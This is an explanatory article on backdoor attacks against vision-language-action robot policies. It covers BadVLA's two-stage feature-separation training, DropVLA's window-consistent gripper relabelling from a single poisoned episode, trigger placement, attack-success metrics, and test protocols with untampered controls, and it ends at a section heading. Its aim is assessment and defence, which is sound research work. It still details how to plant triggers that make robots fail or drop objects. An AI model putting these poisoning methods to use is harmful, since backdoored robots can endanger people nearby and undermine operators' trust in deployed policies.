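# Backdoor attacks on vision-language-action robot policies

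## Robot policies learned from demonstrations, and what a backdoor is

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction, often together with the robot's joint readings, into robot movements. Developers train it on recordings of a robot doing the task correctly, usually while a person steers it. A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in the model during training and that appears only when the model's inputs contain a particular signal, called the trigger. For example, a robot arm that normally picks up a bowl and sets it on a plate may miss the bowl, let go of it in mid-air, or carry out a different task when the trigger is present.

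A policy is the trained model that chooses the robot's next action from what it observes. An episode is one recorded demonstration or one test run of a task, from start to finish.

### From camera image to movement

For one arm with a gripper, the output at each step is seven numbers. *BadVLA* (2025), the paper that brought backdoors to this kind of model, lists three shifts, three rotations and a gripper command. In short form:

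$$a = (\Delta x,\ \Delta y,\ \Delta z,\ \Delta\alpha,\ \Delta\beta,\ \Delta\gamma,\ g)$$

The first three numbers shift the hand along the three spatial axes, the next three rotate it about those axes, and $g$ controls the gripper. The shifts and rotations are relative to the hand's current pose, so a small bias repeated over many steps adds up to a large displacement. A single wrong value of $g$ at the wrong moment can make the robot drop what it is carrying.

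*Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey of the field by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder cuts each image into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language model then processes those vectors in one sequence with the words of the instruction and, in some models, the joint readings. An action decoder converts the result into commands. Because all these inputs end up in the same sequence, an attacker can place a trigger in any of them.

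Models differ most in the decoder. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open 7-billion-parameter model of the same name. Its method divides the usual range of each of the seven numbers in an action into 256 equal bins and gives each bin a token, an entry in the language model's vocabulary. The network produces the seven action tokens one at a time, much as it would produce words, and training penalises it for putting low probability on the token that matches the demonstration.

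Flow matching works quite differently. In the version that Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *$\pi_0$*, describe, training takes a demonstrated block of actions $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes the two:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1$$

The network receives this mixture along with the images, instruction and joint angles, and learns to output the direction $A - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the demonstrated actions. (The paper prints this difference with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with its rule for generating actions.) At run time, the policy starts from pure noise and takes ten small steps along the learned direction to produce a complete block of movements. It uses no bins or token probabilities, so an attack or detector that relies on action tokens would have to be changed to work on this policy.

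Five models recur in the backdoor literature. OpenVLA and SpatialVLA produce discrete tokens, and Li and colleagues describe SpatialVLA as also encoding three-dimensional position in its action vocabulary. π0, π0.5 and SmolVLA use flow matching. π0 joins a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to a 300-million-parameter "action expert", and π0.5 extends it with broader training data, aimed at household tasks. SmolVLA is a smaller model built on SmolVLM, which has 500 million parameters and is the smallest backbone that *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) lists for recent VLAs.

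In the simplest arrangement, called closed-loop control, the policy predicts one action, the robot carries it out, the camera takes a new image, and the policy predicts again. If the arm drifts, the next image shows the drift and the policy can correct it. The loop also keeps a trigger working, because a marked object on the table is part of the input to every prediction while it stays in view.

Many newer policies predict an action chunk, a block of several future actions that the robot carries out before the model processes a new camera image. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) introduced a well-known version of this and named compounding errors as the main difficulty in learning from demonstrations, since one slightly wrong action leads to a situation that no demonstration covered, where the next action is likely to be worse. π0 predicts 50 steps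 at a time, or one second of motion at its top rate of 50 commands a second. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, use chunks of eight actions in simulation and run each to the end before predicting again, which they found improved both speed and success. Because the policy uses no new images during a chunk, a trigger that comes into view just after a prediction has no effect until the next one. The policy also won't react to an obstacle or a hand until then.

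The name "OpenVLA" can be misleading. The original OpenVLA generates one action at a time, taking about a third of a second for each on an A100 graphics processor. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned it to make OpenVLA-OFT, which predicts chunks of actions using a different decoder that outputs all the numbers at once, as continuous values instead of tokens. Yet Li and colleagues list plain "OpenVLA" among the models that predict chunks. Anyone reading about an attack on "OpenVLA" should check which model was attacked, because the two produce actions in very different ways.

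### Imitation, and the route from base model to robot

All these models learn by imitation, or behavioural cloning. In the general form that Li and colleagues give, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right]$$

At each step $t$ of a demonstration, the network with weights $\theta$ receives the observations so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$. The loss is higher when the network assigns a lower probability to the demonstrated action $a_t$. OpenVLA-OFT instead uses the average absolute difference between predicted and demonstrated action values, and π0 uses the squared error of its direction field. All three losses train the network to match the demonstrations.

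The formula has no term for the purpose of the task or the quality of the recording. Suppose that in a few episodes a red mug stands at the edge of the table and the gripper opens too early. Those episodes enter the sum like the rest, so even with correct training code, the network can lower its error on them by learning to associate a red mug with an open gripper. Repetition may strengthen the association. Language models are typically trained for one or two passes over their data, but OpenVLA was trained for 27 because its performance on real robots kept improving.

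Most users of a VLA download a base model, a policy that its makers have already trained on a large, mixed collection of robot data, rather than train one from scratch. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of demonstrations from their own robot. OpenVLA's base training used 970,000 episodes from Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than 70 datasets from many laboratories, and its developers then adapted it to new tasks using 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. π0's base training used over 10,000 hours of robot data, and fine-tuning it takes around 5 hours of data for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest.

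Fine-tuning often leaves most of the base model's weights unchanged. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. In *OpenVLA*'s experiments, LoRA trained 1.4% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and took 10 to 15 hours on a single processor. The resulting policies succeeded in 68.2% of runs, compared with 69.7% for full fine-tuning. A user can therefore have a working policy in which nearly every weight came from someone else, so a backdoor can enter through the base model as well as through the demonstrations.

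### What makes it a backdoor

A tampered policy counts as backdoored only if it performs about as well as an untampered policy when the trigger is absent and does what the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Researchers measure the first requirement by the clean success rate, which is how often the policy completes its task without the trigger, and the second by the attack success rate (ASR), which is how often the attack achieves its aim with the trigger. A policy that always fails does not meet the first requirement, and its owner would soon discover the failure in testing and discard the policy.

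Backdoor attacks are older than robot policies of this kind. *BadNets* (2017) established the basic method with image classifiers. The attacker adds a small mark to some of the training images and changes their labels. After ordinary training, the network gives the attacker's label whenever the mark appears. *TrojanRobot* (2024) applied backdoors to robots with separate modules for perception and planning. *BadVLA* (2025) extended them to VLAs, in which a single network handles every step from image to movement, with no intermediate plan to inspect.

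An adversarial patch can look like a backdoor, since a printed pattern in the scene makes the robot misbehave, but it attacks an unmodified model at run time. In *TRAP* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has a copy of the victim model, including its weights, and computes a pattern that pushes the model's intermediate reasoning and actions towards a chosen behaviour, such as handing a person a knife when told to hand over an apple. The attacker then prints the pattern and lays it on the table, perhaps as a tablecloth, without changing the training data, the weights or the user's instruction.

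An adversarial patch exploits weaknesses that the model already has, so it must take whatever shape the optimisation produces, within limits set for camouflage. A backdoor attacker can choose a trigger more freely, even an ordinary mug, because training creates the link between the trigger and the behaviour the attacker wants. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks by where the attacker first gains access. It places backdoors under the model and data supply chain, whether the trigger is a word, an object or a joint position.

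If a trustworthy copy of the policy exists, showing it the suspected trigger can help distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial patch. In *BadVLA*'s tests, untampered OpenVLA policies completed between 93.3% and 98.3% of their simulated tasks with a coloured block, a mug or a stick in the image, compared with 95% to 98.3% without them, so the objects alone had little effect. An adversarial patch would have disrupted the clean policies too, and replacing a policy's weights with clean ones would not protect against it.

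### What attackers aim for, and what they can change

Attackers have three kinds of aims. An untargeted attack only has to make the task fail. An action-level attack forces one chosen movement at a chosen moment, such as opening the gripper while the arm is carrying something. A task-level attack makes the robot complete a whole sequence of the attacker's choosing, such as picking up a different object and putting it somewhere else.

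Causing failure, forcing one movement and substituting a different task are not equally hard for an attacker, so a result for one aim is weak evidence about the others. Compounding errors help an attacker who only wants failure, since a policy knocked off course tends to drift further by itself. Forcing one movement requires a precise effect, but only briefly. Substituting a task requires the policy to stay competent while it does the wrong thing, correcting its own small errors at each step as it would in normal work.

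Published attacks also differ in the access they assume the attacker has. With data-only access, the attacker can alter or add training episodes but cannot see or change the model or the training code. The natural measure of effort is then the poisoning rate, the share of training episodes that the attacker has altered or added. With training access, the attacker controls the weights, the loss function or the training procedure. *BadVLA* assumes training access and justifies it by the practice of paying outside firms to train large models. That assumption is reasonable for someone who gets a finished model from a stranger, but it has little relevance to a laboratory that trains its own policy, with its own code, on demonstrations from a public dataset.

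### LIBERO, real arms, and what an attack success rate measures

Most published numbers come from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how robots keep learning new tasks without forgetting old ones, and security researchers adopted it later. It has 130 tasks, each with 50 demonstrations that people recorded by steering the simulated arm. Attack papers mostly use four groups of ten tasks. In LIBERO-Spatial, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their position. LIBERO-Object varies the object to pick up, and LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene fixed and varies the goal. LIBERO-Long, which some papers label LIBERO-10, has longer tasks.

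The simulator counts an episode as a success, and ends it, once the arrangement of objects meets every condition for the task, such as "the bowl is on the plate". It does not check how the arm moved them there. If the arm pushes a bottle aside but still delivers the bowl, the run succeeds unless the conditions include the bottle. An attack that changes how the arm moves therefore needs a separate measure. Because the episode ends at delivery, anything a backdoor would have done afterwards never happens.

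LIBERO simulates a Franka Panda, an arm that many laboratories have. OpenVLA reports success rates typically below 90% on real Franka arms, the small WidowX arm and a mobile manipulator from Google. Real runs are slow, so there are few of them. The paper's comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning used 33 runs per method, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so a difference of several points in a real arm's clean success rate may be chance.

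An attack success rate (ASR) can be interpreted only if the definition of success is known. For an untargeted attack, the simplest definition is the share of triggered runs that fail. Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA policies fine-tuned in the original way complete 76.5% of LIBERO episodes on average, and OpenVLA-OFT policies complete 97.1%. A trigger with no effect would therefore have an ASR of 23.5% on the OpenVLA policies and 2.9% on the OpenVLA-OFT policies, because they fail that often without an attack.

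*BadVLA* corrects for this with a formula of its own, which in simpler notation reads:

$$\text{ASR} = 100\% \times \min\left\{\frac{q_0 - q}{q_0} \times \frac{p}{p_0},\ 1\right\}$$

Here $q$ is the task success rate of the tampered policy with the trigger and $p$ its rate without it, while $q_0$ and $p_0$ are the same two rates for an untampered baseline. The first fraction gives the share of normal performance that the trigger destroyed, and the second lowers the score if clean performance was damaged. In one simulated test, picking up a drinks can, the tampered SpatialVLA policy failed every triggered run, but its clean success rate had dropped from 80% to 70%, so the formula gives 87.5%. In the same paper, a BadNets-style attack that paired the trigger with random actions left policies that never succeeded, with or without the trigger. Counting only failures in triggered runs would give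 this attack 100%, whereas *BadVLA*'s formula gives it zero, which is more sensible. Scores from the two measures therefore cannot be compared directly.

Action-level attacks should be measured by whether the robot performs the attacker's chosen action, such as opening the gripper when it should stay shut, and how soon after the trigger it does so. For task-level attacks, the measure should be whether the robot completes the attacker's task from beginning to end. Counting failed tasks captures neither of these. An attack success rate (ASR) of 60% for completing a substitute task is arguably more worrying than 98% for only making the original task fail.

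An assessor is someone who has to judge whether a policy could carry a backdoor or how far to trust a published attack or defence. They can first decide which behaviours to test for, beginning with plain failure, and then which triggers to try. Next, they can trace where poisoned data or weights could have entered. They can then consider whether the tests the policy has already passed would have revealed a backdoor, and whether further training would remove one that those tests missed. Detectors come last, because it is hard to judge a detector without knowing what it has to find.

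## Testing for a trigger that makes the robot fail

The easiest goal for a backdoor is to make the robot fail, and most early attacks did only that. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) re-ran the published attacks on VLAs under one protocol and found that most either spoiled the task or froze the arm. Later papers most often use *BadVLA* for comparison. It appeared as a preprint in May 2025, and NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, published it later that year with nearly the same abstract. The figures below are from the preprint.

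### How BadVLA separates the trigger from the task

*BadVLA* plants the failure in two stages that train different parts of the network. In its tests, the more obvious method of adding triggered episodes with wrong actions to the training data ruined the policy's performance even without the trigger.

In stage one, the attacker trains only the perception module, which turns camera images into feature vectors for the language model. In OpenVLA, the attacker trains just the projection layer, which converts the vision encoder's output into those vectors. In SpatialVLA, the attacker also trains the vision encoder.

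The attacker makes a second copy of each training image with the trigger added, and keeps a frozen copy of the original perception module as a reference. Three feature vectors then enter the loss: $h$ for the clean image, $h^{\text{trig}}$ for the triggered image, and $h^{\text{ref}}$ for the clean image as the frozen copy encodes it. In simplified notation, with $d$ for the distance between two vectors and $\alpha$ for the balance between the terms:

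$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}} = d(h,\ h^{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \alpha\, d(h^{\text{trig}},\ h)$$

The loss contains no robot actions. Its first term grows when the features of a clean image move away from their original values, so training keeps them close to those values. The second term has a minus sign, so training pushes the triggered image's features far from those of the same image without the trigger.

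The paper measures the effect by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Before stage one, the features of clean and triggered images had a similarity of 0.98, so the trigger barely changed the original network's features. After stage one, the similarity was 0.21.

In stage two, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the rest of the network only on clean demonstrations. This stage would look like ordinary fine-tuning to anyone watching.

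The paper also reports results with each ingredient removed in turn. Without the second term of the loss, the policies kept an average clean success rate of 92.1% but had practically no backdoor (an ASR of 1.2%). Without the first term, clean success fell to 74.2% on average and to 38.3% on LIBERO-10. Without stage two, the policies completed no tasks, with or without the trigger. The last result is a little surprising, because the first term is meant to keep clean features where they were. Presumably they still move so much that the original language model can't use them, and stage two trains it to use the shifted features.

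### Why the robot fails without being taught a wrong action

During stage two, the language model and the action decoder receive features from clean images and learn the correct movements for them. They never receive features from a triggered image, so nothing in training determines what they should output for one, but they still have to output numbers. This is a bit like fitting a curve to points between 0 and 1 and then reading its value at 5. The formula gives a value there, even though none of the data was near 5.

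The errors accumulate because the next camera image also contains the trigger, so its features again fall outside anything the rest of the network has learned to handle, and the policy cannot recover. *BadVLA*'s plots of the hand's path show it starting normally, then taking detours and missing the object. The start probably looks normal because each command moves the hand only slightly. An operator would therefore see no sudden jerk and could easily blame the failure on a clumsy policy.

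The method also leaves little evidence in the demonstrations. Stage one uses images and instructions without actions, and stage two uses correct actions, so searching for episodes where the robot does something wrong would find nothing.

With *BadVLA*, the attacker chooses when the robot fails but gives up control over whether the arm stops short, drops the object or sweeps a bottle off the table. The paper's conclusion calls the attack untargeted, and its limitations statement leaves targeted attacks to future work. Huang and colleagues also class it as untargeted. However, *BadVLA*'s project page describes stage one as "targeted trigger injection", and its code repository refers to "precise, conditional behavioral deviations". *TrapVLA* (2026) criticises earlier backdoor attacks for counting any failure as a success, and sets the harder problem of making the robot fail in a chosen way,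 such as grasping a fixed distance to one side of the object.

Other attacks also make the robot fail, but in different ways. *State Backdoor* (2026) uses the arm's joint position as the trigger. In *FlipVLA* (2026), the attacker flips selected bits in a trained model's stored weights, with no further training, so that the model fails when a particular object is in view. A clean training record therefore can't rule out a failure trigger if someone could have altered the weights file afterwards.

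### What BadVLA measured

The main tests used four OpenVLA policies, each fine-tuned on one LIBERO suite, and three triggers: a synthetic block of pixels, a red mug and a red stick. The videos on the project page label the mug yellow, so anyone repeating the test would need to check which colour the model was trained on. A smaller set of tests used SpatialVLA with the pixel block in SimplerEnv, a second robot simulator. The table gives task success rates in per cent, followed by the ASR from the paper's formula.

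| Trigger and tasks | Untampered, no trigger | Untampered, trigger | Tampered, no trigger | Tampered, trigger | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, LIBERO-10 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Block, LIBERO-Goal | 98.3 | 98.3 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| Block, LIBERO-Object | 98.3 | 98.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 98.4 |
| Block, LIBERO-Spatial | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Mug, LIBERO-10 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 96.7 | 0.0 | 100 |
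| Mug, LIBERO-Goal | 98.3 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 96.6 |
| Mug, LIBERO-Object | 98.3 | 95.0 | 100 | 5.0 | 96.4 |
| Mug, LIBERO-Spatial | 96.7 | 96.7 | 95.0 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| Stick, LIBERO-10 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 93.3 | 5.0 | 91.5 |
| Stick, LIBERO-Goal | 98.3 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 94.9 |
| Stick, LIBERO-Object | 96.7 | 96.7 | 100 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Stick, LIBERO-Spatial | 95.0 | 95.0 | 93.3 | 0.0 | 98.2 |
| SpatialVLA, pick up drinks can | 80.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 87.5 |
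| SpatialVLA, pick up object | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| SpatialVLA, move object near another | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 100 |

The trigger's effect is far too large to be chance, but the small differences may be. Every OpenVLA figure is a multiple of one sixtieth, which suggests 60 runs per condition, so one run changes the success rate by 1.7 percentage points. Without the trigger, the tampered and untampered models never differ by more than three successful runs. The SpatialVLA figures are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only ten runs per condition, so the drop from 80% to 70% on the drinks can would be a single run.

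The "OpenVLA" in this table is almost certainly OpenVLA-OFT. The training instructions in *BadVLA*'s repository start from an OFT model, although the paper describes the original model's action tokens. *BadVLA*'s clean success rate of 96.7% on LIBERO-10 also fits OFT, since *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) reports only 49.4% for a policy it calls OpenVLA. The results are therefore little evidence about the original token-by-token model.

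*BadVLA* also tested triggers covering 1%, 5% and 10% of the image, placed in the centre, the top left and the bottom right. Larger triggers worked better, but the 1% patch remained effective, with what the paper calls a moderate loss of attack success. Position made almost no difference. An assessor who suspects a particular mark can therefore start by placing a large copy of it anywhere in the camera's view. A negative result with a very small copy would be less convincing.

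All of these tests took place in simulation, including those with "physical" triggers such as the mug. The paper's conclusion mentions experiments on RT-2, an earlier Google model, but its results cover only OpenVLA and SpatialVLA.

### What the attack success rate rewards

In the formula from the previous section, $p$ and $q$ are the tampered policy's success rates without and with the trigger, and $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the same rates for an untampered policy. For the pixel block on LIBERO-10:

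$$\text{ASR} = \frac{q_0-q}{q_0}\times\frac{p}{p_0} = \frac{96.7-0}{96.7}\times\frac{95.0}{96.7} = 98.2\%$$

The drinks-can task scored only 87.5%, although the trigger was just as effective there. When no triggered run succeeds, as in both of these cases, the first fraction equals 1 and the score is $p/p_0$, the tampered policy's clean success rate as a share of the baseline's. No triggered run succeeded for 13 of the 15 rows in the table, so the differences between their scores, which range from 87.5% to 100%, come entirely from runs without the trigger.

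Noise in the baseline also affects the score. In the tests that removed parts of the method, *BadVLA* again reports 95.0% clean success for the full method on LIBERO-10, but lists a baseline of 95.0% instead of 96.7%, which raises the ASR from 98.2% to 100%. On LIBERO-Spatial with the block, the tampered policy did slightly better than the baseline on clean runs, so the ASR would be 101.8% if the formula didn't cap it at 100%.

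Multiplying the two fractions is sensible for rewarding attacks that are both effective and hard to notice, but the result is less useful for diagnosis. An ASR of 50% could describe a policy that always fails with the trigger and has lost half its normal ability, which its owner would notice quickly. It could also describe a policy that works perfectly until the trigger appears and then fails half the time. An assessor needs all four success rates to tell these two policies apart.

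The formula also doesn't measure what the robot did instead of its task. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) train the policy to respond to triggered images with malicious actions that the attacker specifies, but they score the result with the same formula. Their scores therefore show that the task failed, not whether the robot carried out those actions. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) found that the triggers of earlier attacks often made the robot fail its original task without steering it to the attacker's goal.

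Other papers use simpler measures, each with its own weakness. *AttackVLA* subtracts the success rate with the trigger present from 100%. Its re-run of *BadVLA*, with a pixel patch and a red mug as triggers, scored between 98% and 100% on average for OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-fast, a version of π0 that produces action tokens. This is useful independent support, but *AttackVLA* warns that ordinary failures, which are common in weak policies, inflate the score. SpatialVLA policies carrying *AttackVLA*'s own backdoor completed 14.3% to 23% of LIBERO-10 episodes without a trigger, so a trigger that did nothing would have scored at least 77%.

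*TrustVLA* (2026) instead measures how much of a model's own trigger-free success disappears when the trigger is present. The drinks-can policy would score 100%, because its success rate fell from 70% without the trigger to zero with it. This measure avoids attributing ordinary failures to the attack, but without an untampered policy for comparison, it can't show whether the object would have disrupted any model. *TrustVLA* also repeated *BadVLA*'s attack on OpenVLA and found that it reduced trigger-free success more than the original tests had suggested. In the worst of four LIBERO configurations, success without the trigger fell from 88.4% to 79.8%.

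### Running the test with an untampered control

A robot that fails when a mug is on the table may have a backdoor, or it may just be bad at handling unfamiliar mugs. The assessor needs an untampered policy to tell these apart, and should run both policies with and without the suspected trigger. The comparison is then between two drops in success:

$$\Delta = (p-q)-(p_0-q_0)$$

The first bracket is the drop in the suspect policy and the second is the drop in the control. For the block on LIBERO-10, the result is $(95.0-0)-(96.7-96.7)=95$ points. For the drinks can, it is $(70-0)-(80-70)=60$ points, because the untampered SpatialVLA also did worse with the block in view. With only ten runs, that 10-point drop could be chance, but the control is meant to detect this kind of effect.

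Testing an untampered model as a control also helps distinguish backdoors from adversarial patches, which can make a policy fail without any tampering. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents patch attacks that destabilise a robot's actions. When *AttackVLA* re-ran one of them, untampered OpenVLA failed every episode in all four LIBERO suites. If only a suspect policy had been tested, the patch would have looked like the trigger for a perfect backdoor. Ordinary objects usually have much less effect. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, an untampered model lost at most 1.9 points when the trigger was present.

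The control should have the same architecture as the suspect policy, and the assessor should fine-tune it on the same trusted demonstrations, starting from weights with a reliable origin. If the base model is suspect, a copy from the same download is no use as a control. The assessor can fall back on a different base model, but then a difference between the two policies may reflect their design or earlier training.

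A second check replaces the trigger with a harmless object, called a distractor. In *FlipVLA*, the attacker wants a model that fails with the trigger object but behaves normally with a distractor. For printed marks, *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* uses random and blank patches as controls. If the suspect policy fails with every new object, poor generalisation is a more likely explanation than a backdoor. If it fails with one mug but works with a bowl of similar size in the same place, and the untampered policy works with both, this is strong evidence of a backdoor. The assessor should try several distractors, because a backdoor may also respond to objects that resemble its trigger.

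The trigger should be in view from the first image so that it can influence every action chunk. Each triggered run should start from the same arrangement of objects as a run without the trigger and continue to the usual time limit. The path of the hand is worth recording as well as the final result. With an attack like *BadVLA*, if the paths with and without the trigger start together and then separate, this may reveal a problem even in runs that end in success. The recordings also show what kind of failure occurred, which matters more for safety than another percentage point of ASR.

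A few dozen runs are enough to expose total failure. If a policy fails all 60 triggered runs, its true success rate with that trigger is very probably below 5%, whereas after ten failures in ten runs it could still be about 25%. Weaker effects take more runs to detect. An assessor needs about 140 runs with the trigger and 140 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in success from 95% to 85% at the usual significance level. That could take days on a real arm, so it makes sense to screen many candidate triggers in simulation first and then test the suspicious ones on the robot.

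The test should use the exact policy that will run on the robot, because further training can change the result considerably. Zhou and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of only 31.7% for *BadVLA* on LIBERO after fine-tuning the tampered model on clean data.

A negative result applies only to the triggers that the assessor tried. A policy trained to fail when a red stick is in view may pass every test with mugs and blocks, and its clean success rate doesn't help the assessor choose which other objects to test.

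## Testing for a trigger that forces a single action

*BadVLA* does not control how the policy fails. An attacker who wants the robot to drop an object at a chosen place needs the policy to work normally until the arm has picked the object up, and then needs the gripper to open at the right moment.

Opening the gripper is a convenient action to hijack because almost every task uses it. A robot releases a bowl, a bottle and a mug with the same command, so ordinary demonstrations already train the policy to produce it, and the attacker only has to change when the policy does so. A change in timing can be enough to cause harm, because a bowl released a second before it reaches the plate falls on whatever is underneath, which could be someone's hand.

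### How DropVLA changes the gripper labels

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor of this kind in *DropVLA*. Their attacker has access only to data, and alters a few of the episodes that a victim uses for fine-tuning. They called the attack TabVLA when they first posted the paper in October 2025, and renamed it DropVLA in a February 2026 revision.

In each altered episode, the attacker adds a trigger to the observations and changes the gripper label from closed to open after the trigger appears. In the notation of Li and colleagues' *AttackVLA*, this means changing a 1 to a 0. The attacker can leave the numbers that move and rotate the hand unchanged. The camera images still show the arm holding the bowl while the recorded command is to let go, a mismatch that *BadVLA*'s correct demonstrations don't have.

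Action chunks complicate the relabelling. *FlipVLA* explains that each of the eight actions in an OpenVLA-OFT chunk has its own gripper command. During training, every step of an episode starts a window, with the image from that step as the input and the next eight actions as the target. Neighbouring windows share seven of their eight actions, so changing one label changes eight windows.

Suppose the arm is carrying a bowl when the trigger appears at step 20. The table compares changing the gripper label only at step 20 with changing all the gripper labels from step 20 to step 35. C stands for closed and O for open.

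| Window starts at step | Trigger in the image | Only step 20 changed | Steps 20 to 35 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | no | C C O C C C C C | C C O O O O O O |
| 19 | no | C O C C C C C C | C O O O O O O O |
| 20 | yes | O C C C C C C C | O O O O O O O O |
| 21 | yes | C C C C C C C C | O O O O O O O O |
| 22 | yes | C C C C C C C C | O O O O O O O O |

If the attacker changes only one label, the windows starting at steps 20 and 21 contradict each other. Their images are nearly identical and both show the trigger, but the first window trains the policy to open the gripper at once and the second trains it to keep the gripper shut. The windows starting at steps 18 and 19 weaken the attack further because they link an open gripper to images without the trigger.

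OpenVLA-OFT's loss, the average absolute difference between predicted and recorded actions, settles this contradiction in favour of the majority. Take the eight windows that start at steps 20 to 27, all with the trigger in view, and treat their images as identical. The first gripper command is open (0) in one window and closed (1) in seven, so a prediction $g$ between 0 and 1 has a total error of

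$$|g-0| + 7\,|g-1| = 7 - 6g$$

The error is smallest at $g=1$, a fully closed gripper, and the one changed label does not affect this best answer. A real network could learn some difference between the images, but they are only a fraction of a second apart.

Relabelling the whole block makes all eight first commands open, so the best answer becomes $g=0$. Xu and colleagues call their version window-consistent relabelling. In this simple example, the seven windows that start just before the trigger still contain some open commands, but the clean episodes contain many similar images with the gripper shut, and these should outweigh the open commands.

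### What one poisoned episode did in LIBERO-Spatial

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on 432 episodes from LIBERO-Spatial and tested each policy on 200 episodes. They trained three policies per setting, each with a different random seed. The visual trigger was a red dot near the top left corner of the image, and the text trigger was the word "carefully" at the end of the instruction.

The trigger was absent at the start of each test. It came on once the object had been raised at least 9 cm for 0.02 seconds and stayed on until the object fell below that height. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over the three seeds, in per cent. Clean-task retention is the paper's measure of how well the tampered policy still does its normal task.

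| Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR | Clean-task retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision only | 5.00 | 99.67 ± 0.29 | 98.50 ± 0.87 |
| Vision only | 1.25 | 99.83 ± 0.29 | 99.17 ± 1.04 |
| Vision only | 0.31 | 98.67 ± 2.31 | 99.17 ± 1.44 |
| Text only | 5.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 98.67 ± 0.76 |
| Text only | 1.25 | 66.67 ± 57.30 | 98.83 ± 1.15 |
| Text only | 0.31 | 31.17 ± 53.12 | 98.67 ± 0.76 |
| Vision and text | 5.00 | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 99.00 ± 0.50 |
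| Vision and text | 1.25 | 99.67 ± 0.58 | 98.17 ± 0.29 |
| Vision and text | 0.31 | 98.17 ± 2.75 | 95.50 ± 6.08 |

A poisoning rate of 0.31% means poisoning about one of the 432 episodes, the fewest possible. The paper's abstract gives an attack success rate of 98.67% to 99.83% at this poisoning rate, but the higher figure comes from a poisoning rate of 1.25%, or about five episodes.

The policies trained for 15,000 training steps on four processors, with two windows per processor at each step, for a total of 120,000 windows. An average episode would supply only about 280 of them. Xu and colleagues put the share of poisoned steps at roughly half the share of poisoned episodes, so perhaps 140 windows carried the backdoor.

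The choice of tasks probably helped the attack. Every LIBERO-Spatial task involves moving a bowl to a plate, so one poisoned demonstration resembles the other 431 much more than it would in a varied dataset. The result shows that a single episode can be enough, but it doesn't establish 0.31% as a general threshold.

Scores in the text-only rows vary widely between seeds. With 200 test episodes per seed, a mean of 66.67 and a standard deviation of 57.30 fit scores of 100%, 99.5% and 0.5%. At the lowest rate, the figures fit one policy at 92.5% and two close to zero. The backdoor either worked or didn't, and no policy had an ASR near the 31% mean, so the mean is a poor summary of how reliably a word works as a trigger. The last row's clean-task retention similarly fits two nearly unharmed policies and one at 88.5%. An assessor should ask for each seed's score, particularly when a paper reports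 a middling average.

An untampered policy shown the same triggers scored between 3% and 4%, presumably because of ordinary drops. This baseline is useful for judging weaker effects, but it makes little difference to a result of 98%.

### Where the trigger has to appear

The backdoor still worked after most changes to the red dot. Xu and colleagues tested a policy with a 5% poisoning rate and a vision-only trigger. The attack success rate stayed at 99.5% whether they made the dot 80% transparent, doubled its size or replaced it with a triangle.

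The dot's position did affect the ASR, which fell to 85.5% with the dot at the bottom right and to 0.5% with it in the centre. The latter is one release in 200 episodes, below the untampered policy's rate. A policy trained on the dot and the word together had a higher ASR in both positions, with 100% at the bottom right and 31% in the centre. The centre may be harder because the arm and the bowl are often there, but the tests don't isolate the cause.

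*BadVLA*'s trigger worked almost equally well anywhere in the image, so testing one large copy was a sensible start. The same test could completely miss a backdoor that forces a single action. An assessor who put the red dot only in the middle of the image would have cleared a policy that drops the bowl almost every time the dot is in the corner.

The sensitivity also raises doubts about the vision-only test, which Xu and colleagues use to represent an attacker who places a trigger physically in the scene rather than editing the camera stream. Their dot is overlaid at fixed pixel coordinates. A sticker on the table would stay in the same place in a fixed camera's image, but it would shift in a wrist camera's image as the arm moves.

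### What a reaction time of 0.05 seconds means

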